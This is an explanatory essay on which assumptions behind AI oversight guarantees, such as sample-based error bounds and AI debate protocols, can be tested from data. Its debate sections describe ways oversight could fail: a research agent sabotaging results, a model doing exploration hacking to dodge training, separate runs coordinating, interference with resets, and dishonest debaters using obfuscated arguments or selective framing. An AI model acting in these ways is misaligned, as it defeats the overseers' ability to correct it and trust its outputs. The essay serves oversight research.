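# Which assumptions behind oversight guarantees can be tested from data

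## What it means to test an assumption

People oversee an AI system by checking some of its outputs, either themselves or with programs, and marking the bad ones. They use the marks to correct the system or to decide whether to release it. An oversight guarantee is a bound on how often the supervised system errs, including on outputs that nobody checked. Every such bound depends on assumptions about the inputs, the human judges, the training process and the deployed model.

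UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual form of an oversight guarantee. Some oversight proposals, including a form of AI debate (AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge), come with proofs that a property such as honesty will hold in a (1 − ε) fraction of cases. If the proof concerns an equilibrium between the systems, it applies only if training has converged far enough, and inputs that change after training can cause further errors. Formal verification seeks stronger guarantees that cover the worst case, but these also need assumptions about the environment, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop. Such assumptions are claims of fact, and data can show whether some of them hold.

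### A small guarantee

Suppose a tax office lets a language model answer letters from taxpayers. An auditor takes 300 of last month's letters, and an expert checks the answers and finds all of them right. The office announces that the model gets at most about 1% of letters wrong and that this will hold next year.

The announcement depends on several assumptions that the office did not mention. The 300 letters must be a random sample of the month's letters, and the outcome on one must not help predict the outcome on the next. The expert must recognise a wrong answer when she reads it. The auditor must have decided on 300 letters in advance, rather than stopping when the results looked good. Next year's letters must resemble last month's, which they may not if parliament changes the tax law in January. The model that answers them must also be the one the auditor examined.

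*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits one company's safety framework with admitting that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) require many assumptions, but criticizes it for not stating them. For schemes in which one model monitors another, the paper suggests these assumptions could include that the monitored model's written reasoning is faithful, that the people who attack the scheme to test it are skilled, and that the two models do not collude.

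### Basic vocabulary

A distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If 70% of letters concern income tax and 30% property tax, those two numbers are a very coarse distribution over topics. A sample is one observation from a distribution, here one letter. Samples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when they all come from one fixed distribution and none carries information about another. Drawing letters from the archive by lottery, and returning each before the next draw, gives i.i.d. samples, but taking the top 300 letters off the pile may not.

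A label is the verdict that goes with an input, such as the expert's "right" or "wrong". The marginal is the distribution of the inputs without their labels. Two months can have the same marginal but different labels, for example when the same kinds of letter arrive but a court ruling has made last month's correct answer wrong. The error of a model or rule is the probability that it gives a wrong output on a new input.

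Some guarantees only limit how much worse a rule's error can be than the best achievable error. Suppose the office wants a filter that forwards difficult letters to a specialist, and considers only filters that react to a single keyword. If the best keyword misroutes 8% of letters, the best achievable error, written opt, is 0.08. An agnostic learning algorithm makes no assumption about how the labels arise. Given labelled samples, it returns with high probability a rule whose error is at most opt + ε, where ε is a tolerance the user picks.

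Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. When the mix of topics moves from 70/30 to 60/40, the distance is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1.

### Completeness and soundness

A test of an assumption takes data and either accepts or rejects. It should be complete, meaning that it accepts with high probability whenever the assumption is true, and sound, meaning that it is unlikely to accept when the promised guarantee fails. It needs both properties, because a test that always accepts is complete and a test that always rejects is sound.

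Soundness cannot require a test to reject every false assumption. Goldreich (2016) shows why in *Lecture Notes for Testing Properties of Distributions*. Suppose the assumption is that a distribution is uniform over n outcomes, and the tester may draw s samples. Moving a total probability of about 1/(2s) from the other outcomes to the last one makes the distribution non-uniform, but the expected number of draws affected is only about 1/2. A smaller change would be even harder to detect, so no finite number of samples can settle whether a distribution is exactly uniform.

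The standard remedy is to allow a tolerance. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) uses one for identity testing, the task of checking whether an unknown distribution p equals a known distribution q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tester must accept if p = q and reject if the total variation distance between p and q is at least ε. If the distance is greater than 0 but less than ε, the tester may give either answer.

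For an oversight guarantee, closeness to an ideal distribution matters only because it helps the guarantee hold. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) therefore defines soundness in terms of the guarantee itself. It considers a learning algorithm whose error is guaranteed to be at most opt + ε when the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. The tester must accept with probability at least 3/4 when the inputs follow that distribution. If the tester accepts data from some source with probability at least 1/4, the learner's error on that source must also be at most opt + ε. Inputs that are far from Gaussian may pass, as long as the learner still meets this bound on them.

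Rubinfeld and Vasilyan explain that measuring the learned rule's error on fresh data cannot replace the tester when the promise is relative to opt. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the rule errs on 25% of fresh cases. An almost perfect rule may exist that the learner missed because the inputs violate the assumption, in which case the test should reject. Or the inputs may be exactly as assumed and every rule in the class may err at least 24% of the time, in which case the test should accept. The measured error is 25% either way, so the overseer cannot use it to decide between them. An overseer who cares only about absolute error can measure it directly on fresh labelled data.

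Many everyday statistical checks have no soundness bound. A conventional significance test fixes its false-alarm rate, often at 5%, but not its power, which is the probability that it detects a violation. Suppose the auditor tests the assumption that the tax office's model never errs by reading only 20 letters. If the true error rate is 1%, she finds nothing wrong with probability 0.99^20, or 82%, so a clean result is hardly evidence for the assumption. *To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Compatibility Descriptions of Statistics* (2019) makes the general point that the usual published statistics only measure how badly data and model disagree. A pass counts as certification only if it comes with a statement of how large a violation the test would have caught, and how reliably.

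### Three hundred clean cases

The audit of 300 letters does come with such a statement. If the model's true error rate is q and the cases are independent, the probability of 300 right answers in a row is (1 − q)^300. At q = 0.5% that is 22%, so a clean audit would be unsurprising. At q = 1% it is 4.9%. The probability is exactly 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, which is the upper confidence limit at the 95% level.

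Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, give the bound for N clean cases at confidence 1 − γ as 1 − γ^(1/N), and calculate that lowering it below 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995 clean cases. At that confidence γ is 0.05, whose natural logarithm is close to −3, so the bound is nearly 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without a single death or complication.

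The 95% means that an auditor who follows the procedure repeatedly will report a bound below the true error rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of erring on fewer than 1% of letters.

The test "accept if all 300 cases are clean" is sound against error rates of 1% or more, because a model with such a rate passes less than 5% of the time. Its completeness is weaker, since a model that errs on one letter in a thousand, well below the 1% bound, passes only 74% of the time.

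Current work on language models uses the same statistics. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) bounds the failure rate of a language model acting as a judge. Its proof treats the number of failures as binomial, which assumes that cases are independent and share one probability of failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) considers the same exact intervals for harmful outputs and finds that, when harm is rare, the lower limit stays at zero unless the number of samples is enormous. An audit that finds no failures therefore cannot show whether failures are very rare or absent.

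Hoeffding's bound, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, also applies when some cases fail or the expert gives graded scores. If n independent quantities all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). So n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples are enough to put the average within ε of the expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, a tolerance of five percentage points takes 738 cases and a tolerance of one point takes 18,445. Replacing δ with δ/M makes the bound hold for M different rules at once, and the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of M. The bound is looser than the rule of three because it is more general. On 300 clean cases, its one-sided version gives an upper limit of 7%, while the rule of three gives 1%.

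### What the 300 cases do not check

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the auditor collected ten letters from each of thirty accountants, and every accountant uses a template that the model handles either well or badly. Her sample is then closer to 30 independent cases than to 300, and the upper limit for 30 cases is 9.5%. Mandap and colleagues warn that shared authorship or related prompts can invalidate their own audit bound for the same reason.

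To test for it, she can look for shared senders, but a clean audit cannot show whether errors come in clusters, because it contains no errors. More generally, *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2012) argues that no one can test independence against every form of dependence. For example, a software update might leave the model either flawless or broken for a whole month, with even odds. An audit in a flawless month would look just like an audit of a model that is always good.

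The 300 outcomes also don't show the stopping rule. If the true error rate is 1% and the auditor starts over after every failed audit without reporting it, she has about a 50% chance of getting a clean audit within fourteen attempts.

The test also depends on how accurate the labels are. If the expert notices only half of all wrong answers, zero recorded errors bound the rate of noticed errors at 1% but the true rate at 2%. If well-written wrong answers persuade her every time, the audit gives no useful bound on the true rate. The same problem arises in medicine with drug side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

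Mandap and colleagues prove that after a distribution shift, a change in the distribution between audit and deployment, the error rate is at most the old rate plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. If a tenth of next year's letters concern a tax that did not exist last month, the distance is 0.1 and the bound rises from 1% to 11%, which allows for the model getting every one of those letters wrong. The distance must cover letters together with their correct answers, or it will miss changes in the answers, such as those from the court ruling. The inequality holds even if the distance is unknown, but a numerical guarantee needs an upper limit on the distance. A small sample of deployment documents does not supply that limit unless something restricts what the documents can be.

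### Four verdicts

An assumption is certifiable if a test with both completeness and soundness exists at a practical sample size. "The model errs on at most 1% of the letters in last month's archive" qualifies, given a reliable expert. The auditor does not need to test independence, because she can create it by choosing letters with a random number generator. This random selection only supports claims about the archive, and any clusters in the archive still matter for claims about next month's letters.

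Other assumptions can be refuted by data but not confirmed. One wrong answer refutes "The model never gets a letter wrong", but no number of right answers establishes it. The same is true of the assumption that letters arrive independently of one another. The data may show a particular pattern of dependence, but not finding it doesn't rule out other patterns.

Often, though, an assumption can be certified in a weaker form that still supports the guarantee. The office doesn't need to show that errors never happen if a 1% error rate is acceptable. It cannot certify that this month's letters have exactly the same distribution as last month's, for the reason Goldreich gives, but it only needs the error rate not to have risen, and 300 freshly audited letters bound that rate directly. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan also rely on a weaker condition. No finite sample can certify in total variation distance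 that inputs are Gaussian, but for some classes of rules it is enough to check certain averages. This verdict is probably the most useful of the four, and statisticians seem to have neglected it. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) argues that most available checks are designed to detect violations that are either easy to handle or very general, and that little effort has gone into detecting the violations that would change the conclusion.

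An assumption may also be untestable with the data at hand. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) defines an assumption as untestable if every test's chance of rejecting it, however it fails, is at most that test's false-alarm rate, so no test does better than tossing a coin and ignoring the data. The assumption that next year's letters will be like last month's is untestable today in this sense, because nothing in the archive depends on what parliament does in January. The expert's reliability is also untestable if her own marks are the only record.

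### The kind of access

Whether an assumption can be tested depends on which data are at hand. *To Aid Scientific Inference* separates assumptions that a study's reader cannot test but someone with all the data could, such as the absence of unreported model selection, from those that stay untestable even with all the data, such as the absence of an unmeasured common cause. The auditor's discarded attempts fall in the first group, because nobody can find them in her published report but anyone with her files can count them.

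Computer scientists define a test partly by the access it has to the data. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) defines a tester as an algorithm with a stated kind of access to the unknown distribution and a limit on how often it may use that access. An overseer of an AI system may have inputs alone, inputs with labels, the ability to query the system on inputs she chooses, or the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Queries can even remove the need for a test. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan point out that a learner who can ask for labels may generate inputs that follow the required distribution by construction, though such access is often unavailable.

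How well an auditor can test the assumption that the deployed model is the one she examined depends on her access. If she sees only new letters and the replies to them, a sudden change of style may refute the assumption, but she cannot confirm it from the replies. If she can query both models, she can send each the same 300 randomly chosen letters with the randomness in their replies switched off. If all 300 pairs of replies match, she can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the models differ on at most 1% of such letters. If she has both sets of weights, she can compare the files without using statistics, though she still has to check the prompts and software around the models.

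## The assumptions of a worked-out guarantee: AI debate

The tax office's auditor relied on an expert who could recognise a wrong answer. For some questions, no such expert exists, or she would need months to check the answer. Suppose a company asks the office whether it owes tax in the country, and the answer depends on thousands of pages of contracts and board minutes. If a language model writes the ruling, nobody can tell whether it is right just by reading it, so the office has no reliable labels for training the model or estimating its error rate.

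AI debate is a proposed way to get reliable marks in such cases. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and training rewards whichever convinces a human judge. The debaters narrow the dispute to one small claim, such as whether a certain board meeting took place in the capital. The judge checks that claim without reading the rest of the file.

The first paper on debate, from 2018, proved that a judge with little computing power can settle very hard questions by judging a debate. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* that the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power. They ran debates between people and found that when the debaters are ordinary, a dishonest one can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody can locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

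In the usual example, x is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater asserts that x is prime, divides the candidate factors into ten ranges, and claims separately that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so both know that at least one of the ten claims is false. The honest debater has to say which one, but she would have to factor x to find out, and nobody knows a fast way to factor a number like x. If she guesses, she will probably attack a true claim and lose.

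Barnes and Christiano think judges could learn to reject this trick. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and these were hard to tell from honest arguments. Honest arguments can also be long and fail because of a single error. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because the argument is small enough or because it stays correct unless many steps fail.

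### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a protocol meant to cope with obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, revised July 2026) gives the full account. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is, and the prover must then show where those probabilities are wrong. If neither can locate a flaw, the prover gains almost nothing.

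The following example debate about the company's tax has three levels of subclaims (d = 3) and a parameter ρ, defined below, equal to 4.

1. The prover answers that the company owes tax. The estimator gives this a probability, say 0.3. A trusted random draw comes out "yes" with probability 0.3, and the prover earns 1/256 if the draw agrees with its answer.
2. The prover states whether 0.3 is too low, too high or about right. It then lists subclaims, here twelve signs that the directors ran the company from within the country, and the answer is "yes" if most of them hold.
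3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the twelve subclaims. A second draw picks one combination, and a fixed rule computes the answer it implies, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the prover said "too low", its reward is this number minus 0.3, times a stake of 1/64. If it said "too high", the sign is reversed.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it with a stake of 1/16, and then for one of its own subclaims with a stake of 1/4.
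5. A human judges the last small claim. The prover's reward is the gap between the judgement and the estimator's probability, positive if the prover named the right direction, with a stake of 1.

The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's. On average, the middle rounds reward the prover for noticing that the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its previous probability.

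Suppose the company does owe tax and the prover is honest throughout. If the estimator answers 0.3, it is off by 0.7 and gains 0.7/256 on average in the first step. To appear consistent in the next round, it must also misestimate the subclaims. With ρ = 4, its error can shrink by at most a factor of four per level, so it must be off by at least 0.7/4 on some subclaim, where the stakes are four times as high. The estimator therefore loses 0.7/64 at whichever level the prover exposes the error, and the human judgement exposes any error that remains at the end. Since it gains about 0.003 and loses about 0.011, the estimator does better by answering accurately.

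A dishonest prover fails for a different reason. In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% probability of being true. The prover does not know which claim is false, so it will probably choose a true one, on which the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again one level down, the error there is about 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in general that some estimator of limited size can give probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, a property called outcome indistinguishability.

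### 𝒜-provability and ρ-stability

An honest prover can win only under two assumptions. The first concerns what it knows. Let 𝒜 be the set of strategies available to the prover, such as all neural networks of a given size. A decomposition is 𝒜-provable with probability 1 − γ if a single strategy in 𝒜 correctly answers, for at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions, both the question and every subclaim in its decomposition, including subclaims that no actual debate reaches. The assumption fails for a model that knows an answer from experience but cannot back it up step by step. Barnes and Christiano think this is common among human experts, who can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check.

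The second assumption is argument stability, or ρ-stability. It concerns the rule that derives a claim's answer from the answers to its subclaims. Suppose the correct answers to the subclaims are replaced with random ones, each wrong with probability at most τ, and the errors may be correlated in any way. The decomposition is ρ-stable at a given point in the debate if, for every τ, this changes the claim's answer with probability at most ρτ. It is ρ-stable for a question if this holds at every point that a debate with the given prover might visit.

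Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the definition with a majority vote. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug, say eight of twelve, find that it works. If someone overturns two of the eight at random, each of the eight has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the majority disappears every time. No other pattern of errors with the same τ makes the majority more likely to disappear, so ρ = 4.

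A proof in twelve steps, all of them necessary, is more fragile. If one random step is overturned, each step has only a 1/12 probability of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ = 12. Twelve steps never require a larger ρ, because the conclusion changes only if at least one of the twelve answers does. Every decomposition is therefore ρ-stable if ρ equals the number of subclaims, and the substantive assumption is that a much smaller ρ is enough.

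The first version of the paper defined argument stability through the conditional probabilities of subclaims, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found and fixed the error. The corrected definition limits the error probability of each subclaim on its own. Anyone who had tested real arguments against the first definition would have tested a condition that did not support the theorem.

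### What the theorems guarantee

The main result, Theorem 6.1, has two halves, called completeness and soundness. The two properties of a test have the same names, but here the terms concern the prover's payoff.

The completeness guarantee concerns the honest prover. If the decomposition is 𝒜-provable and ρ-stable, each with probability 1 − γ, then some prover strategy has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions. In the example, this lower bound on the payoff is 1/256.

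Soundness means that for every prover strategy, some estimator holds the prover's average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a tolerance. This half of the guarantee needs neither assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that argument stability matters for the protocol's usefulness but not for its safety. If a true answer has only fragile arguments, the prover loses and the overseer gets no answer, which is better than a wrong one.

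The estimator in the soundness half may be very large. Its size is of order q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims at each step and n is the length of the question. With twelve subclaims, the factor q·2^(3q) alone is about 800 billion. The protocol saves the most work when q is much larger than ρ, which is also when the estimator is largest.

Theorem 6.2 combines the two halves into an oversight guarantee. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here the prover) commits to a strategy chosen in anticipation of the other player's best reply. In an approximate equilibrium, each player may fall short of its best by up to α. Suppose α is below ε/ρ^(d+1), and the decomposition is 𝒜-provable and ρ-stable, each with probability 1 − ε/ρ^(d+1). Then the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

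With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee is an error rate below 5%, provided that each of the two assumptions fails on at most one question in 25,600. By the rule of three, certifying that limit for one assumption at 95% confidence would take about 77,000 randomly chosen questions without a failure, and for each question somebody would have to examine every point a debate might visit.

The limited evidence suggests that real arguments fall short of this. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems written with the first version of the protocol in mind, predicts that most practical computations will contain at least one fragile point. For example, a debater may restate the question before offering evidence, and a mistake in the restatement ruins everything after it. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for two physics questions and found that the judge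 would often need to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater. They thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

### From the theorem to a trained system

Theorem 6.2 describes an equilibrium, so an AI company would need further assumptions to apply it to a particular trained model in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets these out for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. After about twelve hours it sends out a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance with false results. The safety case consists of four claims.

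The first claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, so that neither player could gain much from any change of strategy. Buhl and colleagues would prove that players of realistic size can reach such an equilibrium. They would use flattening rewards and reasonable-looking outputs to show that training has settled somewhere. They have only weak evidence that ordinary training can find the right equilibrium, from a result about simpler games in which every strategy fits in a table.

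Even if training can find the right equilibrium, it may settle elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. They call this view mostly a hunch and leave its evidence box blank. To rule out exploration hacking, they would need "exploration guarantees", evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. They do not know how to get these and call this a major gap. Some evidence for the danger comes from *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), which found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training.

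The second claim is that a system in equilibrium makes few errors. Nobody can check its answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument and counterargument to the end and shows each one to a judge. They need a proof that debate gives nearly the same results, which they expected from the then-unpublished theorem on prover-estimator debate. They also need evidence that the procedure finds the truth. For this they offer theoretical arguments for its structure, trial debates on questions with known answers to test the human judges, and capability tests for the AI model that would imitate those judges during training.

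Each of these has weaknesses that Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. Good research judgement may be hard to defend step by step. A debater could use a term in different senses in different branches of the argument, and a judge who sees only one branch would not notice. Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, because judges may err systematically. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a few wrong verdicts can cause disproportionately many mistakes in what the debaters learn. The second blank evidence box also belongs to this claim. Training reaches equilibrium only approximately, so debate reproduces a slightly disturbed version of the imaginary procedure, and the answers must still be true. This is argument stability again, and Buhl and colleagues were not yet sure how to support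 it.

The third claim is that the error rate does not drift once the system is in use. The company would keep training the system on its current work (online training), with each answer and action open to debate. Buhl and colleagues consider this argument straightforward, though the company would have to show that it retrains often enough. The argument fails if a few errors can do serious damage before the next round of training.

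The fourth claim is therefore that the setting tolerates errors. Experts would estimate how many bad actions effective sabotage requires, and a calculation would show that the agent cannot take that many between resets. If it takes 2,000 actions in a run and errs on 5% of them, it takes 100 bad actions, and Buhl and colleagues assume that each does as much harm as it can. UK AISI's reason for such caution is that standard learning theory treats errors as randomly distributed, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they occur. The calculation fails if separate runs can coordinate or if the system interferes with the resets.

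All four claims equate good behaviour with correct answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) shows that this leaves out some harms. A debater can win with accurate claims and still choose and frame them so that the judge also learns things unrelated to the question, and this may serve another aim.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the case is not strong with current techniques. The theorem has since appeared, but it assumes argument stability and an approximate equilibrium, so it fills neither blank box and does not close the gap in exploration.

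### Reading success off the payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a way around some of these difficulties. They write that one can "read off" whether training has succeeded from the prover's average payoff. In the spirit of Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, this would test the guarantee itself instead of each assumption behind it.

The test rests on the soundness half of the theorem. Let v be the prover's average payoff, and suppose the estimator could lower it by at most α by playing differently. Rearranging a step in the proof of Theorem 6.2 shows that the prover's error rate is at most

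1 − ρ^(d+1) · (v − η − α).

If ρ = 4, d = 3, v = 0.99/256 and η = α = 0.01/256, the prover errs on at most 3% of the questions. Neither 𝒜-provability nor ρ-stability appears in the formula. If either fails, the test remains sound but is no longer complete, because even an honest prover may earn too little, and the overseer then rejects a system that might have been fine.

However, the bound depends on α, which cannot be inferred from the payoff because a weak estimator raises the prover's payoff just as correct answers do. If the best possible estimator could have lowered the payoff by another 1/256 (about 0.004), the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

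Lechner and colleagues construct a simple debate in which a proposer does well while giving wrong answers. The debate has one question with two possible answers, and the proposer supports its answer with one of two arguments. The strong argument makes the judge give the correct answer whatever the opponent replies. After the weak one, the judge repeats the opponent's reply. The proposer starts with a random answer and argument, and changes them only after losing. It therefore starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument with probability 1/4. If the opponent always repeats the proposer's answer, a proposer that starts this way wins every round with a wrong answer. So at least a quarter of all answers are wrong on average, however many rounds are played, while the proposer's expected number of losses is at most 1.5. If the opponent always contradicts the proposer, the expected number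 of wrong answers is also at most 1.5.

The unhelpful opponent is optimal by one common standard, minimising worst-case losses, because in the worst case an opponent loses every round whatever it does. The example does not contradict Theorem 6.2, which requires the estimator to reply almost as well as possible to the prover it actually faces, but it does show how much the theorem's guarantee depends on that requirement.

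Buhl and colleagues and UK AISI both suggest an experiment to test the assumption about exploration. They would freeze the prover, train the estimator further and see whether the prover's payoff falls. A clear fall refutes the assumption, because it shows that the estimator was not close to its best reply. An unchanged payoff does not confirm the assumption, because the extra training may have missed a better reply. This is a serious possibility, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by using an algorithm that they say "cannot be run". Every step of it needs the true answers, which take exponential computing power to obtain. UK AISI thinks this is probably unavoidable. The same model may also play both roles, and if it is exploration hacking, it can hold back as estimator during the extra training too.

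Measuring the average payoff this precisely also takes many debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not calculate how many, so these figures are only an illustration. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the overseer must know the average payoff to within 0.01/256, or about 0.00004. Payoffs range from −1 to 1, twice the range in the earlier version of Hoeffding's bound, so the sample must be four times as large. For 95% confidence, the bound requires 4 · ln(40) / (2 · (0.01/256)²) debates, or about 5 billion. One more level of subclaims multiplies this number by 16.

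Hoeffding's bound allows for the most variable payoffs possible, so fewer debates would be enough if payoffs varied little. But an honest estimator that is 90% sure of the last claim, and right 90% of the time, makes payoffs vary enough that hundreds of millions of debates would still be needed. Every debate ends with a judgement, and people could not make that many. The overseer would have to use the model that imitates the judges, so the measurement would also depend on the assumption that the imitation is accurate.

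The table sorts the assumptions by subject.

| Subject | Assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Questions in use resemble those in training, or retraining keeps pace with the change | An argument from online training; the company must show that it retrains often enough |
| Inputs | Almost every question has a decomposition that is ρ-stable for a small ρ | None; evidence box blank |
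| Judges | People judge the final small claims without large systematic errors | Trial debates proposed |
| Judges | The model that imitates the judges is accurate | Capability tests proposed |
| Training | Ordinary training can find the equilibrium | Weak; a result about simpler games |
| Training | Exploration hacking is the main obstacle to finding it | A hunch; evidence box blank |
| Training | The estimator is close to its best reply, with no exploration hacking | None; further training can refute it |
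| Model behaviour | The prover can answer every subclaim correctly (𝒜-provability) | None; the theorem assumes it |
| Model behaviour | Separate runs do not coordinate, and the system does not interfere with resets or retraining | Regular resets and outside verification proposed |
| Stakes | Serious harm takes more bad actions than the error rate allows | Expert threat modelling proposed |
| Stakes | Correct answers do no harm in other ways | None; Holland and colleagues give a counterexample |

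## Testing a distribution or a function directly

Debate requires that the questions it is used on resemble those in training, which is a claim about two distributions. It also requires a prover that answers every subclaim correctly, which is a claim about the function from questions to answers. Computer scientists have worked out how many observations it takes to test such claims directly, whatever guarantee depends on them.

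The basic task for distributions is identity testing, which checks whether samples come from a known reference distribution, up to a tolerance ε in total variation distance.

### Counting collisions

The simplest reference distribution is uniform over N outcomes. Suppose a clerk draws letters for the tax office's auditor from an archive of 10,000, returning each before drawing the next, and the auditor wants to know whether every letter was equally likely to be drawn. After 1,000 draws, most letters have never come up, so she cannot estimate their individual probabilities. But she can count collisions, which are pairs of draws that produced the same letter.

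The 1,000 draws form 499,500 pairs. If the clerk drew uniformly, each pair collides with probability 1/10,000, and she should see about 50 collisions. If he skipped half the archive, the probability is 1/5,000, and she should see about 100. Chance typically moves these counts by 10 or less, so a cut-off of 75 separates the two cases well, whichever half he skipped.

In general, if outcome i has probability pᵢ, two draws agree with probability Σpᵢ². *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) splits this collision probability into two parts:

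Σpᵢ² = 1/N + Σ(pᵢ − 1/N)².

The last sum is zero only for the uniform distribution. If the total variation distance from uniform is at least ε, the absolute differences add up to at least 2ε, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares add up to at least 4ε²/N. A tester can therefore reject when the sample contains clearly more collisions than a uniform distribution would produce.

The birthday problem explains how many samples this takes. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Likewise, m draws form about m²/2 pairs, so collisions start to appear when m is near √N. A distribution at distance ε from uniform produces at least 2ε²m²/N extra collisions on average, while chance moves the count by about m/√(2N). The extra collisions clearly exceed this chance variation once m is a moderate multiple of √N/ε².

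No other test does much better. With only 20 draws from the archive, the auditor will almost certainly draw no letter twice, whether the clerk used all of it or a randomly chosen half. Twenty different letters from a random half look like twenty different letters from the whole archive, so she can't tell from her sample which he used.

The collision test dates from 2000, but its first analysis showed only that √N/ε⁴ samples are enough. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) lowered this to √N/ε², which matches a lower bound for all tests. With ε measured in total variation distance, the paper's theorem requires 800·√N/ε² samples. For the archive with ε = 1/2, that is 320,000, far more than the 1,000 draws that work in the example, because the proof covers every departure from uniformity and its constant is larger than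 necessary.

Goldreich showed how to turn other references into uniform ones, so testing against them requires at most a constant factor more samples. If the reference is 70% income tax and 30% property tax, the auditor can replace each income tax letter with a random whole number from 1 to 7 and each property tax letter with one from 8 to 10. The numbers are uniform from 1 to 10 exactly when the mix of letters matches the reference.

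### A hundred features

Even √N samples can be too many, because N doubles with each yes-or-no feature recorded. Suppose the office records 100 such features of each letter, including whether it mentions a pension. There are 2^100 possible combinations, so testing whether their distribution is uniform takes about 2^50 samples, or 10^15, even for a large ε. At a million letters a day, collecting them would take about three million years. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto conclude in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) that such lower bounds make standard distribution testing infeasible in most natural settings with many features.

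The uniform distribution is a hard case because the test needs more samples when the reference distribution spreads its probability more widely. If nearly all letters should fall into 10,000 combinations, the test needs about as many samples as it would for an archive with only 10,000 possible combinations. But the office would have to know those combinations and their probabilities in advance.

No finite sample is enough to test arbitrary continuous distributions. Suppose a tester draws m samples to check whether some measurement follows a given Gaussian distribution. For any m, somebody could first draw far more than m² values from that Gaussian and build a second distribution that picks one of these values at random. The tester's m samples from the second distribution will almost certainly contain no repeats, so they will look just like fresh Gaussian draws. Yet the total variation distance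 between the two distributions is 1, the largest possible, because the Gaussian gives the stored values a total probability of zero.

### Data that only come close

Identity testing also has a problem when N is small. Real data never match a reference exactly, and the test has no guarantee for distances between 0 and ε. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) lists misspecified models, imprecise measurements and contaminated datasets among the reasons for the mismatch. If a scanner garbles one letter in a thousand, an identity tester may reject, and the office cannot tell from the rejection whether the mix of letters has changed by 0.1% or by half.

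Under Mandap and colleagues' inequality, a total variation distance of 0.01 raises the office's error bound from 1% to 2%, which the office might well accept, but a distance of 0.5 makes the bound useless. The office therefore needs a tolerant test, which accepts when the distance is at most ε₁ and rejects when it is at least ε₂.

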